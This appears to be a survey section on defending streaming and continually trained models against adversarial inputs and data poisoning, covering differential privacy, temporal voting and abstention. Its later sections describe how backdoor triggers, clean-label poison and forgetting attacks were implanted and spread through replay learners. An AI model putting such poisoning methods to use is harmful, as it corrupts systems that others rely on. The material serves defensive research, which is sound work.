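Many researchers believed that any robust estimate of F2 on streams with deletions needed memory proportional to n, the number of possible items. Nearly all known methods were linear sketches, which multiply the list of item counts by a random matrix chosen at the start. Earlier work had shown that an attacker can gradually learn that matrix from the sketch's answers and then construct a stream on which the sketch fails.

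Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, disproved the conjecture with a method that starts new random sketches while the stream is running. Let z be the list of item counts at some moment and q the changes since then. The total is

F2(z + q) = F2(z) + F2(q) + 2·(z · q)

where z · q multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. An old sketch has seen the whole stream, and a new one has seen only q. If the new changes are unrelated to the old counts, the last term is small, and the algorithm can add the two separate estimates without consulting the old sketch again.

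If the last term is large, the old sketch detects the error and supplies the answer. The term can be large only if q points partly in the direction of z, so the algorithm also uses q to improve a running guess at z. Each correction reduces the squared distance between the guess and z by a fraction of at least α², where α is the permitted error. With α = 0.1, about 1,400 corrections reduce the squared distance by a factor of a million. The old sketch therefore has to reveal information only a limited number of times, even if the stream is very long. The algorithm estimates F2(q) by the same method on shorter pieces of the stream.

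The memory needed grows only with powers of log n and 1/α. In *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem*, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) extended the result to a family of statistics that includes the number of distinct items. By November 2026 the group had reduced the dependence on accuracy for F2 from 1/α⁴ to 1/α², with a computer-checked proof. For 1 per cent accuracy, this factor falls from 10⁸ to 10⁴, and no algorithm can do much better even on fixed streams. Handling adaptive streams therefore takes almost no extra memory for F2, but exponentially more for Kaplan and colleagues' problem.

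Another approach is to assume a weaker attacker. In the usual game, the attacker remembers everything while the algorithm has little memory. *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries*, by Ben-Eliezer, Onak and Silwal, considers an attacker who sees the latest answer and can otherwise remember only k bits. Such an attacker has 2^k possible memory states, and rounding the answers leaves only a few different ones to react to, so the attacker is in effect switching between a limited number of streams written in advance. The algorithm's memory grows in proportion to 2^k, which is a factor of about 1,000 for ten bits and a billion for thirty. This assumption could suit an automatic process that reacts to the latest figure on a dashboard, but not a human attacker, who can write down far more than thirty bits.

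### Differential privacy and its composition theorems

Differential privacy is a stability property that researchers developed to protect people whose records are in a data set. It limits how much any single record can change the result. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set T of possible outcomes,

Pr[A(S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ T] + δ

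With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one record can't make any outcome more than about 10.5 per cent more likely. Algorithms usually achieve this by adding noise. To publish a count with ε = 0.1, for example, one can add random noise with an average size of 10.

Unlike most defences against poisoning, differential privacy has an explicit rule for how its guarantee weakens with repeated use. In basic composition, the ε values add up. If an algorithm uses the same data 100 times, each time with ε = 0.1, the total is 10. Advanced composition gives a smaller total in exchange for a small extra slack δ′:

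ε(total) = ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + k·ε·(e^ε − 1)

For k = 100 and a slack of one in a million, this is 5.26 + 1.05, about 6.3. (Hassidim and colleagues quote a slightly looser version, which gives 7.3.) Because ε is an exponent, the basic rule's total of 10 allows an outcome to become 22,000 times as likely, while a total of 6.3 allows about 550 times. The square root arises because the privacy losses from separate uses vary at random and partly cancel. The basic rule gives a smaller total when there are few uses, here up to about 34.

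These totals apply when every update uses the same records, as when an operator retrains on a whole archive each month. If the learner uses each record in only one update and then discards it, the total for that record stays at 0.1 after any number of updates, because later updates depend on the record only through models that are already private. The total stays the same even if later data are chosen in response to the published models.

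### What privacy does against poison

A limit on the effect of one record implies a limit on the effect of m records. Changing m records one at a time turns the clean data set into the poisoned one. When δ = 0, each change multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so all m changes together multiply it by at most e^(mε).

Suppose a spam filter trained on clean data has a 0.1 per cent chance of letting a particular scam message through. The table shows how high an attacker could raise that chance by changing some of the training records.

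| Poisoned records | Each record used in one update | Each record used in 100 updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.11% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.27% | no limit |
| 50 | 15% | no limit |
| 70 | no limit | no limit |

The guarantee weakens quickly as m grows because m is in the exponent. To give the same protection against 50 poisoned records as against one, ε has to be 50 times smaller, which takes about 50 times as much noise. The right-hand column, based on a total ε of 6.3, shows almost no protection even against a single record.

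When each record enters only one update, the guarantee composes over any number of rounds and can cover a failure at any time during the year. But the attacker's records still add up, as they do under a batch certificate. At seven a month, they reach 70 in the tenth month, and the limit no longer holds.

### Hiding the algorithm's random choices

Hassidim and colleagues use differential privacy to protect the algorithm's random choices instead of the data. They run many copies of an ordinary streaming algorithm and treat each copy's random choices as one record in the protected data set.

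At each step the method counts how many copies disagree with the published answer and adds noise to that count. If fewer than about half disagree, it publishes the old answer again. Otherwise it publishes a noisy median of the copies' current estimates. Because every answer is private, the attacker learns very little about any single copy, so the method can keep using all of them.

The proof relies on a theorem from adaptive data analysis. If someone chooses a question using only differentially private information about a random sample, the answer for the sample is probably close to the answer for the population. Here the sample consists of the copies' random choices, and the attacker's stream is the question. On a fixed stream, each copy is right with at least 90 per cent probability. With ε = 0.01, at least 80 per cent of the copies are still right on a stream chosen by an attacker, so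 the median is right too.

The answer changes at most λ times, where λ is the flip number. By advanced composition, the total privacy loss from λ private medians grows with √λ, and so does the number of copies the method needs. Sketch switching needs λ copies, so for λ = 10,000 the number falls from 10,000 to a multiple of 100, though logarithmic factors and the constants in the proof offset much of this reduction. Kaplan and colleagues' problem has a flip number of about w² and needs memory w, so no general method can do much better than √λ.

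### A language model tuned by majority votes

*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language models. Its method, BBoxER, makes a small random change to a trained model, compares the new version with an earlier one on a whole data set, and uses only the result of the comparison to choose the next change. In the simplest case, each of s examples or users counts as one vote, and the majority determines the result. After b rounds, the method has learned at most b bits from the data.

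If an attacker can change m votes in every round, the probability that the final model differs from the one without the attack is at most

b·(2m + 1)/√(2πs)

The attacker can succeed only if some vote is so close that m changed votes reverse it. If no vote is that close, the whole sequence of models stays the same, so adapting to earlier results doesn't help. The method's guarantee therefore composes over rounds. It also covers a real language model, unlike the exact certificates from control theory.

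The formula guarantees nothing at the scale of the experiments, where b was typically 150 and s was 7,473 school mathematics problems. For a single changed vote per round, it gives an upper bound of 2.1, but no probability can exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 5 per cent would take about 13 million votes per round. Even a billion votes per round would allow only 12 changed votes at that limit. The bound is weak because it adds up the risk over all rounds and assumes that any vote could be close, although a few changed votes make no difference when one model is clearly better than the other.

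In one run, the method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, from 54.4 to 60.0 per cent on test problems. The main experiments measured accuracy and how much the model revealed about its training data, but did not include a poisoning attack.

### When a private algorithm runs out of accurate answers

Differential privacy composes well, but a private algorithm must also be accurate to be useful. Bun, Gaboardi and Wagaman (2026), in *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*, construct a task in which no algorithm can stay both private and accurate for long when the stream is adaptive.

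The stream begins with d secret bits, one per person, followed by lists of d bits that arrive one at a time. After each list arrives, the algorithm must publish its own list, which must agree with the secret bits in slightly more than half of the places, say 52.5 per cent. Apart from this agreement, the published list must be unrelated to every list that has arrived so far.

On a fixed stream, the algorithm can copy the secret once, flip each bit with a probability of 47.5 per cent, and publish this same noisy copy at every step. This is private with ε of about 0.1. The incoming lists do not depend on the random flips, so the answer stays accurate for a number of steps that grows exponentially with d.

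An adaptive attacker sends each published list back as the next input. The algorithm can't publish that list again, because it now matches an earlier input, so it has to make a fresh noisy copy of the secret each time. The attacker can take a majority vote over these copies for each bit. After about 40,000 copies, the vote recovers at least 89 per cent of the secret. Bun and colleagues prove that no algorithm with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05 can remain accurate for that long, however large d is.

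Accuracy fails here. An algorithm that kept publishing its first noisy copy would remain private, but its answers would be wrong. Bun and colleagues cite a general proof that privacy with δ = 0 carries over from fixed to adaptive streams. With a positive δ, privacy may not carry over. For example, an algorithm could publish a random 40-bit password and then reveal all its data if that password ever appeared in the stream. The password has about a one in a million chance of appearing in a fixed stream of a million items, but an adaptive attacker can read it and send it back in the next step.

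The task is artificial, and Bun and colleagues ask whether a more natural one shows the same gap. The result also needs enormous inputs, since with the settings above, the noisy copy reliably meets the accuracy requirement only if the secret has tens of billions of bits. But adaptivity itself is normal in machine learning. In gradient descent, each gradient depends on the current model, and therefore on all the earlier outputs, even if the data set never changes.

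### From stream statistics to learned models

Most of these theorems are about algorithms that output one number, such as a count. A neural network has millions of parameters, and nearly all of them change at every update. Such a model has no obvious flip number, and Ben-Eliezer and colleagues left extending the theory to outputs with many dimensions as an open problem.

The danger of reusing hidden random choices does carry over to poisoning defences. Blanc and Valiant's defence, for instance, trains on a random subsample that the attacker doesn't know. If a learner kept the same subsample for a long series of published models, those models could gradually reveal which examples were in it.

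A secret test set has the same weakness, and here the theory gives usable error bounds. Suppose an operator has 10,000 clean test examples and accepts or rejects each of 100 updates according to its accuracy on them. If all 100 models were fixed in advance, the measured accuracies would all be within 2.0 percentage points of the true ones, with 95 per cent confidence. But an attacker who sees each decision can adapt the next update to it. The attacker might then submit any of about 2¹⁰⁰ models, depending on the decisions, and covering them all widens the margin to 6.0 points.

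The operator can reduce this margin by limiting how often the answer changes, as Ben-Eliezer and colleagues' one-copy method does. If the operator replaces the test set after the fifth rejection, the attacker can see far fewer sequences of decisions, and the margin falls to 3.3 points. Publishing the exact accuracy each time would reveal much more than a yes or no. These margins apply only to accuracy on clean examples, so they don't cover backdoors.

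## Guarantees built on time windows, voting and abstention

Poisoned data cannot accumulate indefinitely if each piece of data stops affecting the model after a fixed time. An operator can arrange this by training only on recent data or by taking a vote among models from different periods. A learner can also decline to answer when it can't tell whether an input is poisoned. Under the right conditions, each approach gives a guarantee that holds however long the stream runs.

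### One model per period

Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, divides the stream into periods, such as months. At the end of each period, the operator trains one new base model on the data from the last n periods, and the latest k base models then vote on every prediction. This is Deep Partition Aggregation with the data split by date instead of by a hash function. With n = 1, an attacker who posts a million items in March can change only one vote, the same as an attacker who posts a single item.

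The proof counts how many votes an attack can affect. If the attack has an earliness of τ periods, only the latest τ models can contain poison. In the worst case they all switch to the same rival answer, so it is enough to check that the original answer would still win. An attack with a duration of τ can happen at any time, and it affects up to τ + n − 1 consecutive models because each period's data goes into n of them. The same check must then hold for every possible position of the attack.

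When k = 9, n = 1 and all nine models agree, the majority vote stays the same after four periods of unlimited poisoning, wherever they fall, because at least a 5–4 majority remains. A fifth poisoned period can reverse the result.

Whether a 7–2 vote survives an attack depends on which periods are poisoned. Poisoning a model that voted with the majority can cut the lead of five by two, so three such models can overturn the vote. Poisoning a model that already voted for the rival doesn't help the attacker. If the attack is still going on, the vote survives four poisoned periods when both dissenters are among the latest four models. It survives three when one dissenter is among the latest three and the other is further back than the fourth, and two when the latest three all voted with the majority. If the attack could have come at any time, the vote is guaranteed to survive only two poisoned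 periods, because the two dissenters split the seven majority votes into at most three unbroken runs, and at least one run must contain three or more models.

This count also works when the poisoned periods aren't consecutive. If an attacker never poisons more than four of any nine consecutive periods, every prediction on which the nine clean models would have agreed stays the same, however long the stream runs. The guarantee composes because the limit on the attacker covers only the latest nine periods, whereas a batch certificate for a growing archive has to count all the poison since the beginning. The defence is also resilient, because nine periods after the last poisoned one, none of the voting models was trained on poisoned data.

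An operator can use the certificate without knowing whether the stored data is clean. If the models vote 9–0, no past attack on four or fewer periods can have changed the answer, because removing its poison would also alter at most four periods.

### The headline test

Wang and Feizi tested the defence on 191,939 HuffPost headlines published over 71 months, from 2012 to 2017. The task was to assign each headline to one of 41 categories using models trained only on earlier months. The 91,329 test headlines came from the last 35 months. A fixed, pre-trained language model, RoBERTa, turned each headline into 768 numbers, and only a linear classifier on those numbers was trained on the monthly data.

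A single classifier was right 54.1 per cent of the time when trained on the latest month and 53.2 per cent when trained on the latest twelve months. With the older data, accuracy rose from 52 to 62 per cent on travel headlines but fell from 59 to 26 per cent on world news.

With n = 1 and k = 24, the defence certified what Wang and Feizi call a sizeable share of the headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Even a unanimous vote of 24 models can't guarantee more than 11 months, or 12 if the tie-break is favourable. A headline counted only if the answer was also correct, which limited the certified share to little more than half even without an attack.

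### Dates, and attacks that end

The theorems allow an attacker to delay data, for instance by blocking someone's upload and posting it later, but assume the attacker can't backdate it. An operator who trains each month's model at the end of that month and then keeps it is fairly safe from backdating, because nothing that arrives later can enter an old model. The risk is greater when someone builds all the models at once from an archive of web pages. An attacker may have edited an old page without changing its date, and so poisoned a month that ended before the attack began.

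The guarantee also requires attacks to end, or at least pause. An attacker who adds one item every month, indefinitely, may eventually influence every vote. Wang and Feizi note that the defence also limits attackers by the number of samples, since with n = 1 each sample changes at most one vote. But overturning a 9–0 vote could then take as few as five poisoned items, one in each of five months, which a patient attacker may find easier than posting a million items in a single month.

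A less obvious assumption is that honest data doesn't react to the attack. Suppose poison in March changes what a shop recommends, so customers click on different things in April. April's data then differs from what it would have been without the attack, even though the attacker has left. April also has to count as a poisoned period in the proof, and perhaps the months after it do too.

### Training afresh or continuing from old weights

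Each base model must also be trained independently of the others. Many operators save time by starting a new model from the previous one's weights. Suppose an operator trains nine monthly models this way, from March to November, and an attacker poisons only the March data. April's model starts from March's weights, May's from April's, and so on, so all nine voting models may carry some of the poison.

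The proof for duration fails here because it needs the models trained after the attack to be clean. The proof for earliness still works, since a model finished in February can't contain poison from March. A 9–0 vote is therefore safe until the end of June, when four models may be affected, but from July there is no guarantee. Later training on clean data may remove the poison in practice, but the bounds available for neural networks are too weak to prove it.

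A compromise is to start every base model from the same fixed model, as Wang and Feizi did with RoBERTa. Their theorems then hold for all poison introduced later, but not for any already in the shared model. The operator must also avoid using last month's model to filter or label this month's data, because that would make the models depend on each other again.

### Does the certificate cover adaptive attackers?

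Wang and Feizi's guarantee covers an attacker who studies each month's model before choosing the next month's poison. Bose and colleagues say that it doesn't, because Wang and Feizi define the attack as poisoning a stored data set in one go. But the theorems hold for every altered data set that differs from the clean one only in the permitted periods, and an attacker who adapts each month still produces one of those data sets. Watching the models can't reveal any secret random choices either, because the theorems assume a deterministic training method.

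The certificate therefore covers adaptive attackers, as long as the honest data doesn't depend on the models. Unlike Bose and colleagues' limit on average harm, it guarantees that the answer to a particular input stays the same.

### Models that read a sliding window

Limited memory also helps against evasion. In *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023) study models that have finished learning and base each prediction on the last w inputs, such as the past few seconds of sound. The attacker can alter inputs before they reach the model, as long as the average size of the alterations over the whole stream is at most ε.

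The defence adds random noise to every input. If an alteration is small compared with the noise, the noisy versions of the original and the altered input look much alike. Let ψ(ε) be a limit on how far their probability distributions can differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely separate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average performance then drops by at most

w·ψ(ε)

whatever the length of the stream. The factor w appears because each altered input can affect only the w predictions whose windows contain it.

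If the noise is normally distributed and the alterations average a tenth of its standard deviation, ψ is about 0.04. Accuracy can then fall by at most 8 percentage points with a window of two inputs and at most 40 points with a window of ten. A window of 25 provides no guarantee. In tests on spoken digits and on motion-sensor recordings of activities such as walking and sitting, Kumar and colleagues also found that smaller windows gave stronger certificates. The defended models stayed above their certified accuracy even when the attacker could alter an input again for each window that contained it.

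Like Bose and colleagues' certificate, this one limits only the average, so the attacker can still choose when the model fails. The attacker could keep the same average by leaving 39 inputs alone and altering the fortieth, perhaps a self-driving car's view of a stop sign, by four standard deviations, which is too much for the noise to hide. The certificate also holds only if the model has stopped learning. If the model also trained on the stream, one altered input could change its weights and so affect every later prediction.

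### Learning when to refuse

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, analyse a learner that receives one input at a time, answers "yes", "no" or "don't know", and then sees the correct label. Honest inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. An attacker can inject any number of other inputs, choosing each one after seeing everything that has happened so far. Every wrong answer counts as an error, but "don't know" counts as an error only when the input is honest.

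The attacker's only real constraint is that every label must be correct under one fixed rule from a known class. Correct labels can still mislead a learner. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, gives the example of a company that floods the internet with favourable articles about itself. A model trained on these articles, all correctly labelled as positive, may learn to associate the brand with positive feelings.

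Suppose the rule is "yes" above an unknown threshold between 0 and 1 and "no" below it. The attacker can keep sending points from the gap between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes", so a learner that has to answer can be wrong again and again. A learner that refuses inside the gap is never wrong, and it seldom refuses an honest point. Among n honest points, only the nearest one on each side of the threshold would fall in the gap left by the others, so the newest point falls there with probability at most 2/n. Injected points can only make the gap smaller. Over a million honest points, this adds up to fewer than 30 refusals on average.

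Such a cautious learner may be useless if the rule is an interval, meaning the label is "yes" only between two unknown numbers. As long as every label has been "no", a tiny interval could lie around any new point, so the learner abstains every time.

Goel and colleagues therefore let the learner guess when a mistake would teach it a lot. They use the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals. Let ρ(k) be the probability that k fresh honest points could still receive every combination of labels from the rules that fit the data so far. The learner starts with k = d and treats each input as follows:

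1. Work out what ρ(k) would become if the label were "yes", and if it were "no".
2. If both values are at least 60 per cent of the present ρ(k), refuse.
3. Otherwise, give the answer that would leave ρ(k) higher.
4. After seeing the label, discard the rules that don't fit it. If ρ(k) has fallen to T^(−k) or less, where T is the total number of rounds, reduce k by one.

A wrong answer cuts ρ(k) by at least 40 per cent, so the learner can make only a limited number of mistakes before k drops. When k reaches zero, the learner switches to the cautious rule. The probability that an honest input triggers a refusal in step 2 is at most 5·ρ(k+1)/ρ(k), which is tiny because the previous stage has already made ρ(k+1) very small.

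Over T rounds, the learner makes on the order of d² log T mistakes on average and refuses at most 6d honest inputs. For intervals and a million rounds, the argument gives fewer than 90 mistakes and at most 12 refusals, however many inputs the attacker injects. Planning for two million rounds adds about four mistakes. But the learner has to know the distribution of honest inputs, and that distribution must never change.

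### A correction, and the cost of not knowing

When the distribution is unknown, the learner can't calculate ρ(k), and an estimate from past inputs would include the attacker's inputs. For classes with d = 1, Goel and colleagues replaced ρ(k) with a count of past inputs whose labels would still be undetermined if the learner ignored part of the data. Heinzler found that their original algorithm didn't work as they had argued. The algorithm chose whichever answer left more labels undetermined. In a threshold problem with many past "no" examples, it always answered "yes" inside the gap, and being wrong did not reduce the count, so their argument put no limit on the number of mistakes.

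In the repaired algorithm, the learner guesses only a fixed reference answer, "no" in this example, and only when at least a inputs would stay open. Each wrong guess then lowers the count by about a, while any round raises it by at most one, so the learner makes at most T/a mistakes. Heinzler also corrected the proof that the learner refuses at most a·log T honest inputs. With the best choice of a, both totals are at most √(T log T), or about 3,700 in a million rounds. Goel and colleagues adopted the new algorithm in a later version of their paper. Heinzler restated their result for known distributions unchanged and analysed thresholds when some labels are randomly wrong.

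Part of the gap between 90 errors and several thousand is unavoidable. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that an adversary can force the total error up to order √T when the learner doesn't know the distribution, even if d = 1. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, show a trade-off between mistakes and refusals: for one class with d = 1, no learner can guarantee both fewer than 31 mistakes and fewer than 500 refusals of honest inputs over a million rounds. To get below about three mistakes, a learner may have to accept 5,000 refusals.

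Yu and Blanchard also give an algorithm for every class with a finite VC dimension, but their proof covers adaptive attackers only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. The algorithm runs a separate learner for every small set of rounds that might be honest. The proof uses sets of at least 2,000 rounds, and even choosing ten rounds from a thousand gives about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets, so nobody could run the algorithm. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) closes the gap between the best algorithm and the lower bound for oblivious attackers, and nearly closes it for adaptive attackers in structured classes.

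### What the guarantees cost

| Defence | Accuracy | Freshness | Computation | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal aggregation | Slightly lower in the headline test | Old models can outvote new ones | One new model per period, k votes per prediction | None required |
| Noise on a sliding window | Noise can lower it even without an attack | Only the last w inputs count | One noisy copy of each input | None |
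| Abstention, distribution known | Mistakes grow with log T | Assumes that nothing changes | Very small probabilities to estimate | At most 6d honest inputs, any number of injected ones |
| Abstention, distribution unknown | Fewer mistakes mean more refusals | Assumes that nothing changes | Impractical for general classes | Often thousands of honest inputs |

Voting treats four months of honest change the same way as four months of poison. If the world changes so that a unanimous answer becomes wrong, a vote among nine monthly models may keep giving that answer until five new models disagree. With 24 models, that takes about a year. Adding more models to the vote reduced accuracy only a little in the headline test, but a spam filter that took a year to recognise a new kind of message would be useless.

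Refusals can also create work in practice, even when a guarantee does not penalise them. If staff review every refused item, an attacker who injects a million inputs can overwhelm them. The operator of a voting defence could refuse fewer items, for example by sending only close votes to a person.

Temporal aggregation adds little training for an operator who already trains a new model every month, because it reuses the old models. Running 24 models for each prediction takes more compute, unless they share a fixed part that runs only once, like RoBERTa in the headline test. For large networks, though, training from scratch takes the most compute. Continuing from the old weights takes much less, but the operator then loses the guarantee that an attack stops affecting predictions some time after it ends.

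## Experiments on classifiers that learn step by step

Few proofs apply to models that continue training from old weights. Most of the evidence about them comes from experiments in which researchers attack a classifier while it learns and count its mistakes.

### Where in the stream to attack

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) reports an early systematic test. The learner was a linear classifier that took one gradient step for each of the 400 examples in a stream. It had to separate spam from other email, handwritten 1s from 7s, sandals from boots, or two synthetic clusters. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance and could alter a limited number of examples.

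They distinguished two settings. In the semi-online setting, only the final classifier matters, as when a company trains a classifier on a stream once and then releases it. In the fully online setting, every intermediate classifier is used, so the attacker wants mistakes throughout the stream.

Attacks that exploited the order of the data did more damage than an attack designed for batch training or simple label flipping. Where poisoning worked best depended on the setting and on the learner's step size. With constant or slowly shrinking steps, attacks on the final classifier altered examples near the end of the stream. Attacks on the whole run mostly altered examples near the beginning, as did the planned attacks of Zhang and colleagues.

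When the step size shrank in proportion to 1/t, attackers altered the beginning of the stream in both settings. This schedule was the most vulnerable of the three. Its first step is 400 times as large as its last, so the classifier depends heavily on a few early examples. Shrinking steps limit the effect of a late attack, but they also preserve the effect of an early one. Wang and Chaudhuri recommended methods in which no classifier depends heavily on a few points, such as averaging the classifiers from the second half of the run, but they did not test this.

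### Four filters

A year later, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, turned to defences. They analysed four rules for rejecting an example before the learner uses it:

- The norm filter rejects inputs that are too large.
- The labelling oracle lets the attacker supply inputs but not labels.
- The centroid filter rejects inputs too far from the average of their class.
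- The Slab filter also measures distance from the class average, but only along the line joining the two class averages.

The centroid and Slab filters use averages from clean data that the attacker can't alter. These averages never change, so the filters don't create the feedback loop that makes a moving filter dangerous.

For the semi-online setting, they asked how many examples an attacker must insert to steer the learner to a chosen target model. Steering it is always easy under the norm filter. An example labelled "yes" pushes the weights in the example's direction, and the filter allows examples in every direction. A tighter limit on the norm only makes each push smaller, and the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

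The Slab filter can make some target models unreachable. Suppose the two class averages lie on opposite sides of the origin and the filter accepts only examples in a narrow band around each. Every accepted example, whatever its label, then pushes the weights in the same direction along the line between the averages. No number of poisoned examples can reverse that component of the weights, so the guarantee composes over any number of updates. But it rules out only certain target models, because the attacker can still push the weights in other directions.

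In the semi-online experiments the attacker tried to reverse the classifier completely, using 80 to 200 poisoned examples. The Slab filter could resist this even with a threshold loose enough to keep 70 to 80 per cent of the clean data. In the fully online experiments, the attacker supplied a tenth of a stream of 400 or 1,000 examples, at random positions. The Slab filter again did best on all four data sets and the norm filter worst. (They did not test the labelling oracle.)

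The harm the attacker did depended heavily on the dataset. Mistakes were rarest on breast cancer records with nine measurements each and most common on film reviews described by 100 numbers. On the film reviews, an attacker facing a weak filter could cause more mistakes than there were poisoned examples.

Two artificial problems explain the difference. In one, the input is a single number and the label is its sign. An attacker who adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones can cause mistakes on at most 10 per cent of the clean examples. In the other, the classifier has 10,000 weights and each clean example corrects only one. A poisoned example of the same length can shift all 10,000 at once, each by a hundredth as much, and the attacker can send about 1,000 such examples between two clean corrections of the same weight. Wang and colleagues prove that this attacker can, with a probability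 above 99 per cent, cause mistakes on at least half of the first million clean examples. So limiting the attacker's share of the data protects a classifier only if it learns quickly enough from clean examples.

The thresholds that kept 70 or 90 per cent of clean examples mostly gave the fewest mistakes, because stricter ones slowed learning. A determined attacker could probably cause more mistakes than these experiments measured. Planning attacks ahead took too much computing for long streams of high-dimensional data, so the simulated attackers only pushed the learner's current model towards a bad one. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, planning made a large difference. The certificates that Bose and colleagues later computed cover attackers who plan ahead, but only for learners with a few dozen inputs.

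### Backdoors that spread from task to task

Wang and colleagues left neural networks and backdoors to future work. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested backdoors in neural networks trained with 11 continual learning methods. Some of these methods penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, some replay old examples or generated imitations of them, and one gives each task its own part of the network.

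The experiments used three scenarios. In the first, the learner knows which task a test image belongs to. In the second, it meets the same classes in changing forms, and in the third, it meets new classes over time. Most tests used ten tasks, each made by shuffling the pixels of the MNIST digits in a different way. The attacker saw only the current task, added copies of some of its images with a small checkerboard in one corner, and gave all the copies the same label. The experiments measured accuracy on test images with the checkerboard.

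Poisoning 5 per cent of the data in a single task cut accuracy on that task's triggered images to nearly zero. The backdoor also worked on tasks the attacker had never seen. For DGR, a learner that replays generated images, poison in the first task brought accuracy on triggered images from every later task close to zero. Poison in the last task lowered accuracy on triggered images from earlier tasks by only about 30 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a learner built to preserve old knowledge also preserves an old backdoor, and that clean knowledge already learned makes a new backdoor harder to implant.

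In DGR the backdoor also spread through the replayed images. The network that generated them learned the checkerboard too and drew it on digits from tasks that had never contained it, so the learner produced new poisoned data for itself at every update. The method with separate parts of the network for each task was least affected when it was told which task an image came from. This fits the proofs for voting defences, which also depend on keeping models separate.

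With only 0.1 per cent of the first task's data poisoned, about 60 images in 60,000, a method that penalises changes to important weights averaged 14.48 per cent accuracy on triggered images across the ten tasks, roughly 80 per cent below the level without an attack. An attacker who poisoned three of the ten tasks at 1 per cent each did at least as much damage as one who poisoned a single task at 5 per cent. Each of the three poisoned tasks could contain a different strip of the checkerboard, which made the poison harder to see.

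The effect was weaker on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the learners forgot the backdoor along with everything else, since they performed poorly on these tasks. If so, better continual learners will be more vulnerable, because they will retain the backdoor for longer.

They also tested a defence that groups training images by the network's internal activity and looks for a suspicious cluster. It flagged 3,021 images, including 2,896 of the 3,000 poisoned ones. This is a good result for one learner with 5 per cent poison in the last task, but the method used the expected amount of poison to recognise the cluster, and 60 poisoned images would be harder to find than 3,000. The attacker also made no attempt to disguise the network activity that the poisoned images produced.

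Poisoned data can also make a learner forget what it has learned. In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) poisoned about 1 per cent of later tasks to damage performance on an earlier one. The simpler version of the attack inserted examples of the old task with wrong labels. The subtler version kept all labels correct and slightly altered examples of the new task so that they affected the weights much as the mislabelled examples did. These altered examples were harder for filters to detect than other kinds of poison. An operator who checks each new task by itself would have little reason to suspect an attack on an old one.

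Hu and Duan's check caught every poisoned task in their experiments, but those attacks were much cruder.

### Updates that lose robustness

A model can also become easier to fool after an update that contains no poison. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) simulated updates by replacing one published CIFAR-10 classifier with another, using seven that had all been trained to resist evasion. For each of 2,000 test images, they searched for a small alteration that would fool the old model, then repeated the search against the new one. They counted a robustness negative flip when they could fool only the new model.

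Even when the new model was more robust on average, the flips affected between 2.5 and 6.3 per cent of images. In one update, the share of images on which an attack succeeded fell slightly, from 41.55 to 40.65 per cent, although 6.3 per cent of images lost their protection while 7.2 per cent gained it. An attacker who keeps a list of failed attempts can try them again after each update, a risk that the average does not show.

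Their remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training, starts from the new model and trains it further on attacked images. Adversarial training normally rewards only correct answers. This method adds two terms that keep the outputs close to the new model's original outputs everywhere, and close to the old model's outputs on attacked images that the old model got right.

The method reduced robustness flips only slightly. Over ten CIFAR-10 updates, the average reduction was 0.18 percentage points, less than the estimated sampling error of about half a point in a single measurement. Over four updates between classifiers for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the average reduction was 0.66 points. A competing method that preserved only ordinary accuracy increased robustness flips by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet.

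Angioni and colleagues also applied the method to the ImageNet models over four successive updates. The updates flipped 1.96, 1.58, 1.66 and 2.02 per cent of images, so the rate didn't rise with repetition, and average robustness improved greatly. But different images can flip each time, so together the updates could have removed protection from as many as 7.2 per cent of all images, when the first model had resisted attack on only 26.5 per cent. A limit on flips per update therefore composes only by addition, as in the error recursion with L = 1.

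### When the ranking of defences reverses

Measuring robustness is harder when the model keeps changing. In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) studied Fuzzy ARTMAP, a classifier that trains on each example once and then discards it. It stores labelled boxes in the space of inputs and gives each input the label of the box that fits it best. It learns by enlarging a box or adding a new one.

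The experiments compared several kinds of adversarial training. One computes all the attacked training images in advance, against a model trained on clean data. Another recomputes them against the current model at every step. The most elaborate uses weak attacks first and stronger ones later, and trains the model only on those that fool it at the time.

They then tested the finished models against transfer attacks, which use images designed to fool a separate network trained on the same data, and adaptive attacks, which use full knowledge of the finished model. The table gives accuracy on USPS, a set of handwritten digits, averaged over a range of attack strengths. It counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

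| Adversarial training | Transfer attack | Adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.4% | 21.7% |
| Attacks computed in advance | 63.8% | 12.6% |
| Attacks recomputed at each step | 57.3% | 25.9% |
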